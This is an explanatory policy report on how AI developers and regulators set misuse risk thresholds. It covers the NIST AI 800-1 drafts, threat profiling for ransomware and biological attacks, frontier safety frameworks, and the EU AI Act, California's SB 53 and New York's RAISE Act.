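# Setting Misuse Risk Thresholds for AI Models and Weighing Them Against Benefits

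## What a misuse risk threshold is

A misuse risk threshold is a stated limit on how much risk of deliberate misuse is acceptable for an AI model. A developer can train or release a model if its risk is below the limit. Otherwise, the developer has to add protections, restrict access or hold the model back. Such limits are needed because the most capable models are so general. A model that helps a hospital's IT staff find holes in their network can help an extortion gang find the same holes, and it is hard to deny the gang that help without also denying the hospital some of it. So far, developers have mostly decided how much misuse risk is too much.

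Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance. Its U.S. AI Safety Institute produced two drafts of a guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), the first in 2024 and a heavily rewritten second in 2025. "Dual-use" means that the same abilities serve good and bad ends. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many purposes.

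### The basic terms

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, so it excludes accidents. The 2025 draft's measure of risk combines the probability of the harm with its size. Neither is much use alone. A wave of fraudulent emails is close to certain but does modest harm per message, while an engineered epidemic is very unlikely but could kill millions.

Different people could misuse a model in different ways, so it makes more sense to assess misuse risk separately for each threat profile. A threat profile describes one threat: who acts, what they try to do, how the model helps, and how harm follows. The same ability can appear in several profiles. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of automated searching for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state would use differently, so each needs its own profile.

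Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. It may be only an attitude that managers share. A threshold is that tolerance written down as a limit that someone could later show the organisation had crossed.

A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, covers four such measures. Two work on the model itself (filtering its training data and training it further afterwards), and two work on its release (monitoring use and controlling who has access). The report adds a fifth practice, testing before release, which doesn't stop attackers directly but informs the decision to release and the choice of other safeguards. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because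 a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It is usually the figure to compare with the threshold when deciding whether to release a model, and it depends on how well the safeguards work. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often brittle", because a model trained to decline harmful requests would often comply when the user reworded them. A developer who assumes a weak filter will stop most attackers will underestimate the residual risk.

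### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for limits on quite different things. Five researchers, including Schuett and Williams, tried to distinguish some of these in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments to NIST on its first draft.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit, suggested to NIST that no deployment should carry more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the death of more than 1,000 people. This is the most direct kind of limit because it applies to the harm itself. Outsiders can argue about whether it is too lax and compare it with limits in other dangerous industries. But a risk threshold cannot settle a case when nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose assessors put the chance at 1 in 5,000 and admit they could be off by a factor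 of ten either way. The true figure might then be as low as 1 in 50,000, well within MIRI's limit, or as high as 1 in 500, which is double the limit. MIRI itself acknowledged that there were no good methods for telling whether a model had crossed a probabilistic limit.

A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do without adequate safeguards. For example, a model that can give an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon might be barred from general release until strong safeguards are in place. Capability thresholds are attractive because a developer can test for an ability before release, using benchmark questions or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. But the result doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether they could manage the rest of it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute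 noted in 2024 that many attacks also need equipment, a means of distribution and other things that a model does not supply. Tests can also mislead. The institute warned that cheap benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic testing fails to confirm, and MIRI replied that easy tests, badly run, can also make a dangerous model look harmless.

A stricter relative is the red line, which Schuett and colleagues define as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

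A compute threshold limits, or more often flags, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The best-known figure is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to notify the US Department of Commerce about models above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so they can tell early and easily whether a model will cross the threshold. Schuett and colleagues call training compute a good but imperfect proxy for capability, and they proposed using the same figure to decide which developers should follow the more demanding practices. That seems an appropriate use for it. The threshold doesn't account for who might misuse a model, and it can miss small specialised models, such as tools for biological design.

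An outcome-based threshold, which is not in Schuett and colleagues' list, is the point at which a model would make a specified harmful event possible. A hypothetical rule might forbid release if the model would let a criminal group shut down a region's hospitals for a week when the group could not otherwise do so. Such a threshold keeps attention on real harm, and a board member with no technical background can understand it. But it doesn't include a probability, so it doesn't help rank a likely event against a remote one. No laboratory test measures it directly, so someone still has to work out which abilities would make the event possible.

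These kinds of threshold work better together than alone. Schuett and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled, but that capability thresholds can be checked more reliably. They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and base release decisions largely on the capability thresholds. It is hard to say how much is lost in converting one into the other.

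### NIST's two drafts

Official guidance first set out the task in detail in July 2024. In Practice 2.1 of its first draft the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk that it considers unacceptable, and gave five recommendations for doing so:

- Define a risk threshold for each threat profile, based on an assessment of the harm a successful attacker could do.
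- Account for how far the model makes the malicious task cheaper, lets more people accomplish it, or raises its scale or quality.
- Weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks.
- Keep refining the thresholds as the profiles change, or as the organisation's risk tolerance does (because expected benefits have grown, for instance).
- Consider how legal and regulatory duties affect which thresholds are acceptable.

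Other parts of the July draft relied on these thresholds. Under the draft, a developer planning a more capable model should first estimate the risk by combining the model's expected abilities with the probability of theft, then adjust or halt development until the risk is within its thresholds. It should widen access to a finished model only when the misuse risk is within its tolerance. But the draft gave no sample threshold and no method for weighing benefits, so two developers could both follow Practice 2.1 and set limits a hundredfold apart.

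The January 2025 draft dropped the separate threshold practice. Under the new Practice 2.1, developers should match each anticipated capability with suitable protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute now recommended considering the costs and benefits of those protections, and considering risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect legal duties. Expected benefits were still included, as one factor that can change a tolerance. The clearest difference is in documentation, where a developer would record how it chose its protections and why it thinks them adequate, rather than the thresholds themselves, as in the first draft. These records give outsiders more explanation to read, but not necessarily a threshold to check the developer against.

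Both drafts recommend a margin of safety, larger for risks that are more severe or less certain, but they define it differently. In the 2024 version, it is a gap between the estimated risk and the organisation's tolerance, so a developer stops short of its own limit. In the 2025 version, it is a buffer between the estimated risk and the real risk of the deployment, which allows for error but doesn't refer to a limit. The 2024 definition is more useful for setting a threshold.

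### What the commenters wanted

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft, credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists five main changes. The list doesn't include dropping the threshold practice, so the notice gives no reason for it. The public comments show what people had asked for, but they don't establish why NIST dropped the practice.

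RAND and MIRI had asked for incompatible things. *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), from RAND, a US policy research organisation, called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds. MIRI wanted numerical thresholds and objected to developers setting them alone. It said independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise the thresholds, and ideally qualified third parties would set or approve them. For the most severe risks, where the numbers are least trustworthy, it wanted an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

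Schuett and colleagues disagreed on one central point. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable for a comparison with a risk threshold to determine whether a model is released. They also complained that the draft left "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" undefined and seemed to use them interchangeably. Since no best practice existed for setting risk thresholds, they wanted the draft to give less firm advice and acknowledge several approaches: borrowing limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, or looking at the risks people already accept.

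Industry groups worried about being held to a standard nobody could measure. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) called an organisation's own risk tolerance a "subjective" benchmark and predicted that people would read it as a demand for zero harm. It wanted NIST to match its recommended practices to what is technically feasible and label the rest "aspirational", partly because legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law. Both SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) favoured judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing tools already make possible. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk. None of the four requests in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) concerns thresholds.

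SIIA's complaint about subjectivity and MIRI's demand for outside review respond to the same problem, which is that developers set their own limits. The January text does not fix this. If anything, a tolerance kept inside the organisation is harder to examine than a written threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (March 2025) recommended that companies decide which risk levels are unacceptable before they measure the risk. Otherwise, a company that already has its test results and a launch date will be tempted to set the acceptable level just above the risk it measured.

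Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and the draft appears never to have become final. Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives its status as "processing consultation" and lists the close of comments as the latest event. NIST has since published later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. The work now sits with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as it is named in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). On 24 November 2026 that centre released a new draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. It is unclear how the new draft relates to AI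 800-1, which for now is best treated as an unfinished voluntary checklist.

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The developers also agreed to assess how close their models were to breaching those thresholds and to explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

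This is firmer than either NIST draft about publishing limits and about what happens when they are crossed. But it defines a threshold less precisely, since the wording could describe either a probability of mass death or a score on a capability test. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is "intolerable", and in practice each company decides for itself.

This led developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities require which safeguards. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their comments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, and another 13 developers had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025. Schuett and colleagues describe the usual way of writing a framework as "somewhat unstructured". Developers first draw up threat profiles, then use uplift studies and risk thresholds to define tiers of capability.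 Companies' thresholds differ a good deal, for biological and chemical weapons as well as for cyberattacks.

### The order of work

Someone setting or judging a threshold can make the process more structured by taking the steps in a fixed order. The first step is to define the threat profile, because the limit has to apply to a specific threat. The second is to check for a legal minimum, because there is no point in debating a limit laxer than the law allows. The third is to choose the limit itself before any results are in, as the Center for AI Policy advised. The limit then has to be turned into something testable, usually a capability threshold, and the developer runs the tests.

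Developers weigh benefits after testing the model against the threshold, whereas Practice 2.1 of the July 2024 draft had them weigh benefits while setting it. Under that approach, a developer who expects large benefits or revenues can argue for a higher threshold until the model fits under it. If benefits enter only after the test, they can decide between options that are already within the threshold. Some economists would object that this rules out risks that are worth taking for their benefits, and that objection deserves serious consideration. The last step is revision, which recurs because attackers learn, safeguards fail and laws change. Any of these can require developers to return to the profile.

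## Describing each threat before setting its limit

Developers have to describe a threat before setting its limit, because nobody can check a model against "a small risk of cyberattacks" without knowing who the attackers are. In its January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers write these threat profiles before training a model, using real data, case studies or expert opinion, and add more as new kinds of misuse appear.

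### What goes into a profile

The institute wants a profile to describe the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, and how relevant the model's abilities are to each task.

Developers are often vague about who the attacker would be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of a possible attacker from twelve developers' safety frameworks. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, was unusually specific about cyberattacks, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon described the attacker in its weapons scenario only as "a non-subject matter expert", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

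Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has tiers with boundaries that an outsider could check. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Rating the attributes separately can show, for example, that a small extremist cell has plenty of knowledge and patience despite having little money or equipment, which a label like "low-resourced" would hide.

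A ransomware attack is a good example of a chain of tasks. Criminals use software to encrypt a victim's files, then demand payment for unlocking them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models an attack on a medium-sized firm by a criminal group of about ten people. Without help from AI, the group's estimated chances of success are 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running its code there, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading to other machines, 80% for encrypting the data and 30% for collecting the ransom. The group has to succeed at every step, so even if nothing else goes wrong, its chance of collecting a ransom is only about 3%.

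Because the chances multiply, the overall chance depends heavily on which step the model improves, so an assessor needs to identify the step rather than write only that "the model helps with ransomware". Perfect help with running code would double the overall chance, since that step starts at 50%, while perfect help with encryption would raise it by only a quarter. Collecting the ransom seems to leave the most room for improvement, but the cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed about it more than about most steps. Some doubted that a model's skill at coding would carry over to negotiation, and sceptics pointed out that payment often depends on the victim's policy.

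The assessor has to choose a unit for the harm and decide what to count. For cyberattacks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested including indirect losses, such as revenue lost while systems are down, and the cost of defences. It acknowledged that some harms, such as those to privacy or national security, are hard to express in dollars.

### One capability, several profiles

Criminal groups and states would use a model's skill at finding software flaws differently because their aims and resources differ. A ransomware group wants money and can attack any firm that hasn't patched a known flaw. There are many such firms, so a model helps the group mainly by letting it attack more of them in a year. A state usually wants a particular target, such as a defence contractor or a power grid. That target may have already patched the known flaws, so the state may need to find a new flaw, and it can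 spend months looking. It also already employs experts, so a model that is no better than they are may only save it some time.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguished three ways a model can increase cyberattacks. Automation lets each actor make more attempts, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility brings in actors who could not have attacked before. In its example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an operation's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the same people can carry out 25% more. The institute warned that the real effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

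The two actors also need different levels of reliability from the model. A criminal group scanning thousands of web servers can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, whereas a state's operators inside a closely watched network may get only one try. A test that allows many attempts therefore helps measure what the criminals gain but could badly overstate what the state gains.

Each profile therefore needs its own limit. Ransomware attacks are frequent enough for an assessor to estimate yearly losses and how much the model would add to them. An attack on a power grid is rare and very costly, so it makes more sense to limit its probability. A single limit on "finding software flaws" would have to cover both threats. If the developer set it with the grid in mind, it might withhold a model that would mostly help firms repair their own software. A limit based on ransomware losses could miss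 the danger to the grid, because years might pass without any losses from a grid attack.

### Actors and screening for chemical and biological threats

The 2025 draft has a separate appendix on chemical and biological misuse, in which the U.S. AI Safety Institute first separates states from everyone else. States often have teams of scientists, specialised facilities and strategic aims. For non-state actors, the institute offers three illustrative categories:

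- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant branch of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise and few resources.

Developers can then assess each actor's expertise, time, access to materials and skill in using AI models, including getting around safeguards. They can also ask which barriers the model would lower. It may well help with technical barriers, such as troubleshooting in the laboratory. It helps less with operational ones, such as the need for a facility, though it might suggest ways to manage with less. It may also lower motivational barriers, which are easier to overlook. If a model makes a complicated project look manageable, someone who would otherwise have given up may try it, so the number of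 attempts could rise even if the chance of success does not.

Combining actors, weapons and barriers produces far more scenarios than anyone can study closely. The institute suggested taking a representative set and screening it by three factors.

*Severity* is the size of the harm if the actor succeeds. Agents that spread from person to person or have no reliable treatment deserve particular attention.

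*Counterfactual effect* is the model's marginal risk, which can differ between actors. Someone who can buy an industrial chemical from a legitimate supplier gains little from a model that explains how to make it.

*Likelihood of overcoming barriers* is the chance that models will become able to get the actor past specific obstacles within the assessment period.

The institute gave no formula for combining the factors. It seems reasonable to drop a scenario in which the model would add almost nothing. A low score on the third factor is a weaker reason to drop one, because the score depends on a forecast of what models will be able to do. Developers should revisit that score with each new model. The institute thought detailed profiles were necessary mainly when a model might extend what malicious actors can already do with chemical or biological agents, which is a sensible limit. For other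 models, comparing them with similar ones already in use is usually enough.

### Which threats get a profile

Large developers use broadly similar tests to decide which threats belong in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, lists four features of such threats in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): the model adds to the risk, the harm could be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has five criteria, under which a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has almost the same list but no separate "measurable" test, though a threat counts as plausible only if Meta can define a scenario to simulate.

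"Net new" is the hardest of these to apply because much depends on how an outcome is worded. Meta uses the term for outcomes that could not be achieved today at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost without general-purpose AI. "Criminals extort hospitals" would not qualify, since they already do, but "criminals extort hospitals at a tenth of today's cost" might. Meta includes large-scale scams, although scams already exist, because automation could make them much cheaper to run.

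Murray and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. They combined types of actor, target and attack, and favoured combinations that have been common historically. They then removed duplicates, unrealistic pairings (such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure) and cases where they expected AI to make no real difference, which left nine scenarios. This approach suits cybercrime, where there is a record to consult. It would work poorly for biological attacks, which have been so rare that their absence from the record proves little, so a developer probably needs both rules.

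Legal requirements can also add to the list of threats a developer tracks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit Californian and European requirements, also includes harmful manipulation.

### Common errors

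Some profiles are too broad to show which test to run. An easy way to spot one is to ask two testers to design an experiment from it separately. If the actor is simply "terrorists", one tester may recruit biology graduates for a month and the other may give members of the public an afternoon, and both will have followed the profile. Zhang raises the same problem for automated tests, where someone has to decide whether the model gets five tries at a task or a hundred. Without a described actor, developers have no basis for choosing, and their results can't be compared. Tests run before the profile is ready may also settle little. The Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports biology and chemistry tests of recent models. The tests could not rule out that most of the models had reached the lab's early-warning level, and the paper concludes that any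 further claim would require detailed threat modelling.

A profile can also go wrong if it is built from existing tests, because steps that are hard to test, such as obtaining materials or laundering a ransom, get left out. A warning sign is that every task in the chain matches a benchmark. Murray and colleagues handled this problem fairly well. They had two suitable benchmarks, both for technical hacking skills, and none for social engineering (tricking people into giving access). They kept social engineering steps in their models, estimated them from the hacking scores and listed this as a limitation. Those estimates are shaky, but readers can see where they are. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion carries a similar danger, since a serious threat could be left off the list only because nobody has yet found a way to measure it.

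Finally, developers may leave out frequent harms because no single case is a catastrophe. If every profile on a list ends in mass casualties, the list probably has this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, even though both are prominent risks. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists fraud and abusive imagery with weapons and cyberattacks as misuse that outside auditors should examine.

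Such harms are specific enough to profile. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with law enforcement and policy experts on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. They split each crime into a series of innocent-looking requests, as a real fraudster might. The text models they tested gave relatively little help unless the user worked hard to get round the safeguards.

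Developers can reply that their frameworks exist for extreme risks and that other company policies deal with the rest. Meta takes this position on harms that are gradual or partly repairable. Dividing harms this way is fair as long as the other policies also set limits, because otherwise some harms have no threshold at all.

### Two invented profiles

The two profiles below and their figures are invented. The figures describe a typical year before the model exists, and they are baselines for measuring what the model adds, not limits.

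| | Ransomware (invented) | Biological attack by a novice (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Criminal groups seeking money | One person with malicious intent and little training |
| Chain of tasks | Enter a network, take control, encrypt data, demand payment | Plan, acquire an agent, produce it, release it |
| Where the model might help | Finding flaws, writing code, running more attacks at once | Explaining the science, troubleshooting |
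| Harm | Financial losses to victims | At least 1,000 deaths |
| Attempts per year | 200 groups × 10 attempts = 2,000 | 1 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk | 100 successes × $2 million = $200 million in losses | 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack |

The ransomware calculation uses the same four factors as Murray and colleagues: actors, attempts, success and damage. Their estimates give an idea of how uncertain real figures would be. They started with roughly 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators, and narrowed these down by size, target and method to about 10, each making about 200 attempts a year. By coincidence, that also comes to 2,000 attempts. But their plausible ranges were 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts each, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000.

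The biological figure is harder to check. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one such attack in a century is only about 10%. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of a century without an attack would still be more than one in three.

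## What the law already requires

Laws in the European Union, California and New York take some choices about thresholds away from the developer. A law could define which harms count, require the developer to state a threshold, or set the acceptable probability of harm. A figure such as "50 deaths" gives only the size of a harm, but it is easily mistaken for a limit on risk, which would also need a probability.

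### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in the revoked US executive order. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money, so it can cover many kinds of misuse, but lawyers could easily disagree about whether a particular wave of fraud is serious enough to qualify.

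Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them (including by attacking them as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention thresholds, which come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this another way.

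The Code has a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable:

1. The developer defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers mainly describe what a model can do, they must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justifies in writing why this keeps the risk acceptable.
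3. It leaves a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later changes in how people use the model.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

The last step is the most demanding rule in any of the laws discussed here, because a developer that fails its own test isn't allowed to carry on as before. But the developer writes that test and the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so a developer with lenient risk tiers and a well-argued justification could meet every step.

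The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or recall it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, which are a separate part of the Act.

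### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first law of its kind in the United States. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning, and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts their number at about five to eight.

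The definition of "catastrophic risk" is easy to get wrong. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident with one of these results:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

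The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries often state this imprecisely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* joins the two lists with "or", which implies that expert-level help with a weapon is enough, however small the harm. Brookings mentions deaths but leaves out serious injuries. Older descriptions may also give the wrong number, because an earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

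Of the two invented profiles, the law covers the novice's biological attack if the model gives expert-level help, because the attack would kill at least 1,000 people, 20 times the statutory number. The law almost certainly does not cover the ransomware. It counts damage from a single incident, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million, so the attacks would still not be covered if total losses rose tenfold, to $2 billion a year. The criminals also direct the attacks themselves, whereas the law covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. It is unclear how much direction is "meaningful". A gang that picks a target and leaves the model to work for a day might not be providing meaningful oversight, so more attacks may meet this condition as models need less supervision.

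SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Under this exclusion, a developer can disregard what its model repeats from a textbook, but not information otherwise available only from a rival's model.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This report calls these capability thresholds, and the law doesn't require developers to base them on a risk threshold. The framework must also cover safeguards based on the assessments, review before deployment, and the use of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

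The developer then has to comply with its own framework, which turns a formerly voluntary promise into a legal duty. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. The developer can change a threshold, even loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

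### New York and the federal government

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. While RAISE was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that its test of responsibility was narrower than SB 53's because RAISE required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

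Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments also removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

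As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to set misuse thresholds for AI developers or override these state laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to follow the state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own for incident reporting, but not for the duty to publish thresholds.

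The federal government has relied more on voluntary agreement. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

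### No law fixes the probability

| | Which harms count | Must the developer state a threshold? | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Broad definition, no figures | Yes, if it follows the Code | None fixed; the developer justifies its own judgement |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Yes, for capabilities | None fixed |
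| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Yes, much as in SB 53 | None fixed |

SB 53 comes closest to specifying a probability with the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". The phrase excludes far-fetched dangers, but its purpose is to identify the risks a developer must manage. The act does not forbid releasing a model that carries such a risk.

Suppose a developer publishes a framework under which it would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone kill 1,000 people. MIRI's suggested limit for an event of that size was 1 in 1,000 for a whole deployment, so the developer would be accepting at least ten times as much risk. It could still comply with SB 53 by following the framework and describing the risk honestly. In the EU, the Commission might well reject the developer's justification, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure that the developer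 would have exceeded. Because the Commission can order changes, a common standard might emerge from such disputes over time.

Legislators have twice come close to setting a limit. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither bill gave a numerical limit, so courts would have had to decide case by case what counted as unreasonable. But a court could have found that a developer's threshold was too lax, whereas under SB 53 it mainly has to decide whether the developer followed the threshold it wrote.

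There are reasonable arguments for leaving the number out. Risk estimates are so unreliable that a probability limit set in law would mostly lead to disputes about the estimates, and a statutory capability threshold could be out of date within a year. But without a number, developers can comply with very different limits, as they could under NIST's first draft. SB 53 does require them to publish their capability thresholds, so outsiders can compare those, but not to state the probability of harm they accept.

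### Writing for the regulator

OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both regimes. It is the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow, but under the EU Code it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland, whose board oversees systemic risk, is responsible in the EU.

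OpenAI's acceptance procedure follows the Code closely. It describes tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with pre-set scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. Reaching such a score doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI also considers expert views, specialists' attempts to misuse the model, and more expensive outside evaluations. It then makes a final "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

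The safety margin works in two ways. OpenAI treats the best performance it gets from a model in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. An outsider can check whether the company followed this cautious rule in a particular case. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is within that level, the company records why, including which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning.

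The document never gives the acceptable level of risk as a probability. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, so it presumably has figures, but readers can't tell what probability would have stopped a release. The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". That seems hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, unless the longer, unpublished framework contains them.

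The document also departs slightly from SB 53 by referring to more than 50 "fatalities" and leaving out serious injuries. This may not matter legally, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example within a broader definition, but differences like this are why a developer should check its thresholds against the statute and not against another company's summary.

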